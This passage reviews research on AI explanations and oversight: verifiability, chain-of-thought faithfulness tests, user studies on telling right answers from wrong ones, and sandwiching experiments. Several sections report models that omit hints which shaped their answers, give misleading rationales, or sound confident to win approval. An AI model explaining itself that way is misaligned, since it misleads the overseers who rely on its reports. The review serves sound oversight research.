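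But people trust thermometers because someone has compared them with other thermometers, and because a thermometer's reading does not change to suit whoever looks at it. A model that writes its own explanations may adjust them to suit the reader. All three of Guo and colleagues' quantities assume fixed frequencies, which researchers estimate from cases with known answers. Suppose training for approval then makes every explanation sound confident, as in the lens-model illustration. If overseer Y judges by tone, Y accepts all 100 answers and scores 0, which is 15 points worse than with no explanation. If Y checks the steps instead, Y still scores 22.5, as long as the flaws are no harder to spot. Both methods had scored the same in the original cases, so no one could have predicted this difference from those scores.

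A defender of the first view can reply that researchers should measure again whenever the model changes. The framework allows for this, and it already handles uncertainty about payoffs by taking the worst case over many possible ones. But measuring again requires new cases with known answers, and overseers need explanations most where nobody knows the answers. Human experts are a closer comparison to the model than thermometers are, since experts can also choose their words to win approval. Patients can trust a doctor partly because other doctors can examine that doctor's reasoning and results. So one person can reasonably rely on a signal without checking it, as long as somebody keeps checking that it still works.

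### Explanations as a way to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only so far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The paper counts an explanation as helping only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, a demanding standard that researchers call complementary performance.

Their main example is a maze, where the question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI just answers yes, a person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may take a long time, but checking one is quick, as with problems in the class NP.

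Even a poor AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible labels for each image, an AI that is right 10% of the time, and explanations that show perfectly whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could accept the AI's label when the explanation shows it is correct and do the task unaided otherwise, which would make them right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. Accepting the AI's labels more often without checking them could only lower accuracy, so the whole gain comes from checking.

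Small changes to the maze problem affect how useful an explanation is. If the AI answers that the maze has no solution, it has no path to draw, and a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that no solution exists. If the AI draws 90% of a path, Fok and Weld expect it still to help, because completing it takes little effort. If a person must decide which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit helps little. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to all three would be enough. But a drawn path proves only that an exit is *at most* that far away. If the AI drew a needlessly long path to the nearest exit, a person who traced all three paths could pick the wrong exit.

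Many of the explanations researchers have tested don't allow even this. Highlighted words in a product review show what influenced the AI, not whether the review is positive. A highlighted sentence from a trusted reference work, by contrast, can settle a factual question. Explanations of the first type may sometimes expose a glaring fault, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lungs. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because an AI can have plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and a bad reason doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

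Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In eight of them, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Fok and Weld judge that in five of the eight, the explanation made it possible to check the AI's answer. In the other three, people and AI together also outperformed either alone when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

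This pattern fits their theory well, but they classified the explanations after the results were known. For example, they count the written arguments in the reading experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues as uncheckable, and the interactive explanations in a similar experiment, which did help, as checkable. The interactive explanations may well have helped because people could question the AI. Timing how long people need to check an answer, before anyone knows which explanations work, would be a stronger test.

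In a direct reply to Fok and Weld, Guo and colleagues argue that being verifiable and being useful coincide only when an explanation directly reveals the truth. They argue that an explanation can also help by prompting people to make better use of what they know. A notice that a model is unreliable on chemistry questions doesn't verify any answer, but it helps a chemist know when to ignore the model. Similarly, participants in Seong and Bisantz's aircraft experiment did better once they understood how the decision aid worked.

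The worked example also supports this reply. A Y who goes only by tone scores 22.5, compared with 15 for the unaided overseer and 0 for accepting everything the model produces. This Y meets Fok and Weld's standard for complementary performance without checking anything, so the "only" in their claim is too strong. Fok and Weld can still make the weaker claim that gains from checking are more likely to last when the model's style changes.

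### When nobody can check everything

Fok and Weld acknowledge that checking is a matter of degree and that some answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, can't be verified in advance. Their account of reliance suggests what to do in such cases, because they call relying on an AI appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person. On this definition, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They reject the common definition, on which reliance is appropriate whenever the AI turns out to be right, because nobody can apply it until the outcome is known.

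But if the overseer can't check the answer, that expectation has to come from the AI's record. The second view then relies on the first and has the same weaknesses. The record may come from different cases, and an overseer who always defers has a catch rate of zero.

Partial checking can do better than this, depending on what remains unchecked. Suppose a solution has fifty steps, one of them false. An overseer who checks ten at random has a 20% chance of finding the false one. If an opponent points to it, as in debate, the overseer needs to check only that step. The nearly complete maze path is a favourable case because the person can see the gap and fill it. A proof may still be worthless even if 90% of its steps are sound, since the false step can be anywhere in the rest.

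### The argument on the page and the process behind it

People who ask whether an explanation gives the model's true reasoning may be asking whether its argument is sound, or whether it describes the process that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that process. Anthropic distinguishes faithfulness from legibility, which is how well a reader can understand the text.

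An argument can be sound without being faithful; a proof, for example, is valid no matter how its author found it. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, although they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time.

A recent result in mathematics resembles their maze. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao shows how to check it. One short calculation shows that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant always equals −2, which makes the function reversible near every point. Another shows that the function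 sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could recover the starting point from that result.

Finding the function was much harder. Tao notes that about 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, while a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 that can vary, so a brute-force search would probably have failed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirms the result with proof-checking software. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen write in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI did not explain the example, and that they could account for its terms but not for their coefficients. The missing explanation does not cast doubt on the answer, because the check does not depend on how anyone found it.

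An overseer who wants to know what a model is trying to do has no such check. The explanation is evidence about a process the overseer can't see, and an unfaithful explanation is bad evidence even if every sentence in it is true.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

In one common test, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both did so less often on harder questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

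A trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that other tests rated many such traces as faithful, and that in some settings, models given more room to write mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time. It also reports that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that the hint often seems to bias the reasoning as the model writes it, rather than the model inventing an excuse afterwards. An overseer could still check each step of the biased reasoning, but could not tell from the trace what had biased it.

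Other tests measure whether the written steps affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) took the reasoning that 16 models wrote while judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school mathematics problems, and removed one sentence at a time. For most general-purpose models, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. The paper calls such reasoning decorative, but the answer may also stay the same because another sentence repeats the removed content, or because the question is easy.

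Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a finer measure on small models solving mathematics problems. They stopped a solution after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that frequency when the step is added. In one solution, two remarks that the model might have made a mistake looked equally important. The first did not change the frequency, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

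Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. These models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A model trained for the task came close to the best possible result on wrong solutions but recovered little of the available information on right ones. An overseer who reads a correct solution may therefore be able to confirm each step but not tell which steps mattered to the model's answer. Often few did, since the smallest model in its thinking mode was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its solutions.

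The most relevant test for judging a model's aims is whether its explanations help anyone predict what it will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the first models' answers to slightly different cases, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, for example, the score would be 6/30, or 20%.

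The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models reach their answers. They also helped predictors more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models can draw on some information about their own workings. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them.

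In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question once, so chance may have played a part, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A reader could find the principle reasonable and accept the first decision because of it, but would be wrong to conclude that the principle guides the model.

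It is unclear whether more capable models will explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict would change, and found that the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found similar upward trends in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. The two studies may also be measuring different things. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training a model to do better on one faithfulness test may not improve its results on others.

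Faithfulness can also matter for judging answers when the overseer's check is incomplete. Suppose a model recommends one of ten suppliers and correctly reports that supplier's prices and delivery record. The overseer can confirm every figure, but can't tell whether this supplier is the best choice without examining the other nine. An overseer who hasn't done so is trusting that the model compared all ten on price and delivery. If a remark in the prompt steered the model to this supplier instead, the recommendation could be bad even though every figure is accurate.

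## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Overseers can only partly check most answers, so it matters whether explanations help them judge those answers. Researchers have disputed this since at least 2021, when Gagan Bansal and colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* They asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy more than showing them the AI's confidence did.

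That looks like a change in criterion without a change in sensitivity. But many of those explanations were only highlighted words. A language model can write out a whole argument, which gives readers more to check and also more to be impressed by. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that there is no standard measure of whether such justifications help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, several recent studies report how often people accepted right and wrong answers, which is enough to estimate d′ and c.

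### Explanations that mainly increase agreement

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People seem to have relied on length as a surface cue, though being more confident in an answer doesn't necessarily mean accepting it.

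Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, directly measured whether people accepted an AI's answers. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. People saw its answers either alone or with an explanation written by GPT-4o, links to three sources, or both.

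| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

d′ was negative because people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations clearly made people more lenient. They may also have improved d′ slightly, but with 308 judgements in each cell, a change of 0.17 could easily be due to chance.

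Sources, by contrast, raised d′ by about half a unit and hardly changed the criterion. Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because people chose whether to click, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so.

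Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil has more than two thirds of its continent's people, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Noticing the contradiction about Brazil required comparing 213 million with two thirds of 430 million, so some readers must have been responding to the content. However, the contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so we don't know whether a contradiction would also have made people less likely to accept right answers.

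Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether people agree with an AI's predictions more often when its explanations are worded more persuasively. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

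People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme style had the weakest, perhaps because its exaggerated language made readers suspicious. So having an explanation seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was. The explanations added no facts about the person, since participants could see the same table as the model.

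Explanations may have made people worse at telling GPT-4o's right predictions from its wrong ones. The better evidence for this is an exploratory analysis that separated the two, in which the additional agreement came largely on wrong predictions. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, but this feedback apparently did not prevent the additional agreement. Accuracy did not differ between the groups, but that alone would be weak evidence. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so people who followed 5 percentage points more of its right and wrong predictions alike would gain only 2 points of accuracy, which the experiment might not have detected.

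A field experiment found a similar increase in agreement among people doing real screening work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute) make 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals for improving health. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and some also saw its rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, but seeing the rationale made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation without improving their decisions any further.

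*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes what appears to be a newer version of the research, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. A "right" decision here means one that agrees with the panel's, a weaker standard than a factual answer, especially for unconventional ideas.

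Lane and colleagues also found that evaluators tended to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, so they may have used coherence as a cue. But the same problem arises as with quotations in the trivia tournaments, because GPT-4 may write its most coherent rationales about plainly weak proposals, which evaluators would have rejected anyway.

### A closer look at traces and two-sided explanations

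In the exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy. The study also tested a summary of the trace and a one-sided argument that the answer was right. DeepSeek R1 answered the problems and wrote the traces, and other models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
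|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Neither d′ nor Palod and colleagues' own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports their claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative". False trust was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

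The one-sided argument made people about as lenient as the trace did, and people who read it accepted the most wrong answers. The two-sided explanation hardly changed how lenient people were. In a regression in the paper, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times higher with the one-sided argument than with the two-sided explanation (p = .017). The difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation was not significant.

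With only 25 people per group, each d′ is estimated from roughly 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If we treat the judgements as independent, the trace's advantage over the answer alone is 0.42, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The two-sided explanation's advantage is 0.38, with an interval almost as wide. Both probably helped, but neither interval excludes zero. In the regression, two-sided explanations made correct verdicts more likely than the answer alone did (p = .032), yet the paper's interval for the same comparison in percentage points runs from −2.6 to 17.0. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.4 in d′ would take more than 80 people per group, and determining whether traces or two-sided explanations are better would take a far larger study.

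Even this small sample suggests an upper limit on how well people can judge answers with the trace. At the top of the interval, their d′ would be about 0.9, and an overseer with no bias towards accepting or rejecting would then classify about 68% of answers correctly. Traces may help people who can't solve the problems, but those people still make many mistakes.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the one-sided argument helped most often (83.0% of the time) and the trace least often (56.5%), although only the trace came from the process that produced the answer. We can reconstruct how people judged the answers in each case from the published percentages.

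| Explanation | Rated helpful? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Reasoning trace | No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Two-sided explanation | Yes | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Two-sided explanation | No | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they did not find the trace helpful. With two-sided explanations, people did better when they found the explanation helpful, and no better than chance when they did not.

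So the two formats may have produced similar values of d′ in different ways. When a model has difficulty with a problem, its trace may be harder to follow. A reader could then reject the answer because the trace was confusing, without knowing what had gone wrong, which would be cue reading. The two-sided pattern looks more like reasoning, since people judged better when they felt they had understood. This is only weak evidence, because some of the groups are very small and people gave the rating on the same screen as the verdict. Someone who had decided to reject an answer may have called its trace unhelpful for that reason.

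It is also unclear how readers use a two-sided explanation. In one example from the paper, the model correctly found the value of an integral to be π²/4 − 2. The answer contained no real mistake, so the case against it listed mistakes that someone *might* make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. When an answer is wrong, the case against it may name an actual fault. A reader might follow the reasoning and check that fault, or might reject the answer without checking anything, because the objection is specific rather than full of "if" and "might". To find out which readers are doing, researchers could rewrite the empty objections in specific, confident language and see whether people start to reject right answers.

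A study of legal judgement also supports showing more than one side. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people to pick the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations with "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against the possible answers instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the correct provision were about 11 times as high with the evaluative version. For example, if 20% of people had chosen correctly with a conventional explanation, about 73% would have done so with the evaluative one. The interval is wide, from about 4 to 28 times, but even the lower end is a large effect.

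That comparison covers only cases where the AI was wrong. An aid that made people distrust all the AI's answers would also do well in those cases, so we can't tell from the figure whether people gained sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for accepting answers. People were also much better at avoiding large errors than near misses, and overseers of capable models will probably see more near misses.

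### When people can find the error

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depended heavily on the task. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid. They gave an answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation.

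The second experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20, four of which had help from an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. People who read a language model's explanation did so in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = .055).

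Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups got their answers from different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both the answers and the explanations for one group, while a network built for these puzzles supplied the answers and probabilities for the other. One system's wrong answers may have been more tempting than the other's. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to give it the counts, so its explanations may not have been very good.

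The third experiment used LSAT questions, with ChatGPT-5 as the adviser. Eighty students worked in four groups, and the AI was again right on six of ten questions.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
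| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Greater leniency can't explain this result, because it would have made people agree more often with right answers but recover less often from wrong ones. With the model's explanation, both rates went up. These students also beat the deference baseline of 60%, which few groups in such experiments do.

Recovery is a demanding measure because, even if a hesitant tone warns a reader that an answer is wrong, the reader still has to work out which other answer is right. So these results are good evidence that the students used the content of the explanations. They are not conclusive, because no group answered the questions without AI. If students could already solve many of the questions alone, they would have needed only a cue for when to ignore the AI.

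The paper also reports identical statistical test results for recovery and accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error. The difference in accuracy is large, and follow-up tests support it. Recovery succeeded in 38 of 80 cases with the model's explanation and 22 of 80 with the answer alone. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the cases were independent, but they may not be, because each student contributed four.

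Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with the LSAT because the questions and the explanations are both verbal. A reader can compare a sentence of the explanation directly with a sentence of the question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. But the LSAT explanations came from ChatGPT-5 and the shape explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ChatGPT-5 may write better explanations.

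In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked people to locate any error in a solution, which tests more directly whether they follow the steps. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems and presented its reasoning in six formats. The researchers then planted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Fifty participants marked the faulty step or said there was none.

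| Format | Preferred overall by | Saw an error in sound reasoning | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps with an agreement score from repeated attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

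People found 95.5% of the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning and raised few false alarms. They could hardly have relied on tone or length, because they had to identify the step containing the error. But the conditions were favourable, since the solutions averaged fewer than four steps and the participants knew they were looking for errors. The result shows that people can follow a short argument when asked to, but it doesn't show that they do so when they only have to accept or reject an answer.

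The design may also have helped participants. Each one saw the same problem in all six formats, with the error in only some of them, so they could have spotted it by noticing that two versions disagreed.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that served them worse. This is true of the format with a separate plan, which was the most popular and among the worst for finding errors. They say the same of the subproblem format, because participants most often named it as best for locating errors and it had the most false alarms. But people located 90.5% of the errors in that format, the second-best result, so their opinion of it was not far wrong. The false alarms were also few. Each format had only 50 judgements, split between sound and faulty solutions, so false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two people and five.

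Finding a wrong step is easier than understanding how the steps produced the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), participants saw one marked step in a model's reasoning and four earlier ones, and had to say which of the four would change the marked step if removed. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In Lim and colleagues' study, participants agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. These findings are about how a model produced its answer, so they don't show that people cannot check the argument itself.

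### When a trace makes an AI overseer stricter

Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a detailed trace made some of the checking models reject correct work, although one might expect it to make them accept mistakes. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements. One request was for a French restaurant in Nashville with a reasonable price, good food and good service. The right recommendation met all three requirements, while the wrong one was too expensive, and the overseer could see a customer review complaining about the price.

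Each recommendation came with no trace, a short trace, a detailed trace, or a detailed trace with an added claim that a particular requirement had been double-checked. The researchers filled in the same templates for right and wrong recommendations, so the traces contained no information about which recommendations were right.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the trace. But when the reviews did not name the restaurants, they wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. Estimated sensitivity (d′) was roughly the same, at 2.4 without a trace and 2.7 with the detailed one, so the main change was a stricter criterion for accepting recommendations. However, because the overseers caught almost every error, d′ depends heavily on a statistical correction for rates close to 100%, and the study could not have detected a modest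 change in sensitivity. It also does not show what would happen with errors that are hard to see.

Some of the rejections were reasonable. The instructions told the overseers to verify claims against the evidence, and they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described if it didn't give the name. They gave this reason for about 60% of the false rejections. When Chen and colleagues added the names, no overseer gave this reason, and false rejections fell sharply. But in three of the five models, false rejections still rose with the detail of the trace. For Gemma 3 27B, they rose from 5% without a trace to 30% with the most elaborate one. Some overseers seem to have assumed that a restaurant failed any requirement the reviews didn't confirm. False rejections barely changed for the other two models, both versions of Claude Opus.

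Chen and colleagues estimate that the few extra errors caught with a detailed trace would justify the additional false rejections only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work. That could be true in some safety settings. In most others, the trace would not be worth using, particularly since a stricter instruction might have the same effect without it.

### Telling reasoning from cue reading

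Whether an overseer accepts or rejects an answer reveals little about how they decided. Finding the faulty step or correcting a wrong answer reveals more, because a reader who goes by tone or length would struggle to do either. The best evidence that overseers are reasoning therefore comes from the planted errors, the LSAT questions, and the self-contradicting explanations in Kim and colleagues' study, although most readers in that study missed or ignored the contradiction.

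The evidence for cue reading is more circumstantial. Length affected confidence, evaluators preferred consistent rationales, and people seem to have treated confusing traces as a warning. None of these studies changed a cue while keeping the argument the same and then measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues came closest by varying the style, but style had little effect beyond that of having an explanation at all.

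Where agreement rose without a clear gain in sensitivity, as it did with the explanations studied by Kim and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, people may simply have become more willing to defer. That would not require reasoning or valid cues. The AI overseers also changed their criterion, but in the opposite direction, towards rejection.

Even if the gains in d′ from traces and two-sided explanations are real, we can't tell from these results whether people reasoned about the answers or relied on cues. The same goes for sources, since a reader might open a link and find the answer or might just notice that a source looks unrelated to the claim.

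The tasks where people found errors all gave the reader the whole problem in words and an argument short enough to check against it. Explanations did not help with the visual puzzles, even though the whole problem was in view. Explanations also did not help people predict students' grades, where the table of facts did not settle the answer and a sensible explanation could still support the wrong prediction.

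## Where the gains in oversight experiments came from

Most people in those studies read an explanation and then gave a verdict. Overseers can often do more, such as ask the model follow-up questions or look things up. In a well-known experiment, people who could question a chatbot did far better than either people or the chatbot alone. Later work suggests that much of the gain on factual questions came from what the people already knew.

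### Sandwiching

When a model knows more than everyone who checks it, nobody can tell whether the checking worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature.

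Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions, all with four options, came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

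| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model beat the deference baseline by about 18 points on both tasks. They could not have done this just by agreeing with the model more often, so they must have had some way of telling when to believe it.

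Bowman and colleagues looked for the source of the gains in the participants' notes and conversations. On exam questions, participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. They asked it to define terms before asking for an answer. They also asked whether each option was true or false and looked for inconsistencies. They reset the conversation between options so that the model had no access to its earlier answers. One participant called this "a natural way to cross-examine the assistant's answers". On story questions, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

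The experiment was small, with five people working on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had done far better alone than the model did. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, though their accuracy hardly improved with practice. Overseers of hard questions usually can't get this feedback. The model also made participants overconfident. When the four remaining participants' combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

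### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, checked the transcripts to see whether cross-examination had helped. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. Participants who reset the conversation at least once, as the true-or-false method requires, were also less likely to be right. In a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, the gap in message counts was wider, at 3.6 versus 5.8. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add in the conference version, *Confirmation Bias*, that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

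We would expect this if participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who does this can beat both the model's score and their own unaided score without assessing any of the model's output.

A rough calculation shows that the rule could account for the whole gain. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right on each, they would score about 57%, which is what they scored alone. If they instead took the model's answer on the questions they didn't know, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored.

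The close match is partly luck, since the figures come from four people and a hundred questions in each condition. The calculation also assumes that the model did as well on questions people didn't know as on those they did. If it was right on only half of the questions they didn't know, the rule would give about 71%, and cross-examination could account for the remaining four points. Some of those points could come from participants getting better answers out of the model rather than judging its answers better. They often asked it to work step by step, and a prompting method that included this raised the model's own score.

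Researchers can't tell from the transcripts how much cross-examination helped. People probably ask more questions when they find a problem hard, and they are more often wrong on hard problems. Longer conversations could therefore end in wrong answers more often even if every extra message helped. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign each participant a message limit.

The gain from this rule shrinks as models improve. Let *k* be the share of questions people know the answer to and *m* the model's accuracy. If the model is equally accurate on the questions people know and the ones they don't, the rule's accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, so the gain over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*).

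| Model's accuracy | Gain if people know 43% of answers | Gain if people know 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 18 points | 4 points |
| 75% | 11 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 4 points | 1 point |

Even these figures are probably too favourable. As a model learns more, the mistakes it still makes will tend to be on questions that people can't answer either. If people can't answer any of the questions the model gets wrong, they add nothing, however much else they know.

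On the story questions, however, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy in either the original data or the replication. Recchia and colleagues point out that the rule would have helped little there, because participants had no time to read the story and so could not already know the answer. The same rough calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score. Participants could find the model's quotations in the story and see whether they supported its answer, so this part of the experiment is better evidence that people can check a model's claims.

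### When people know little themselves

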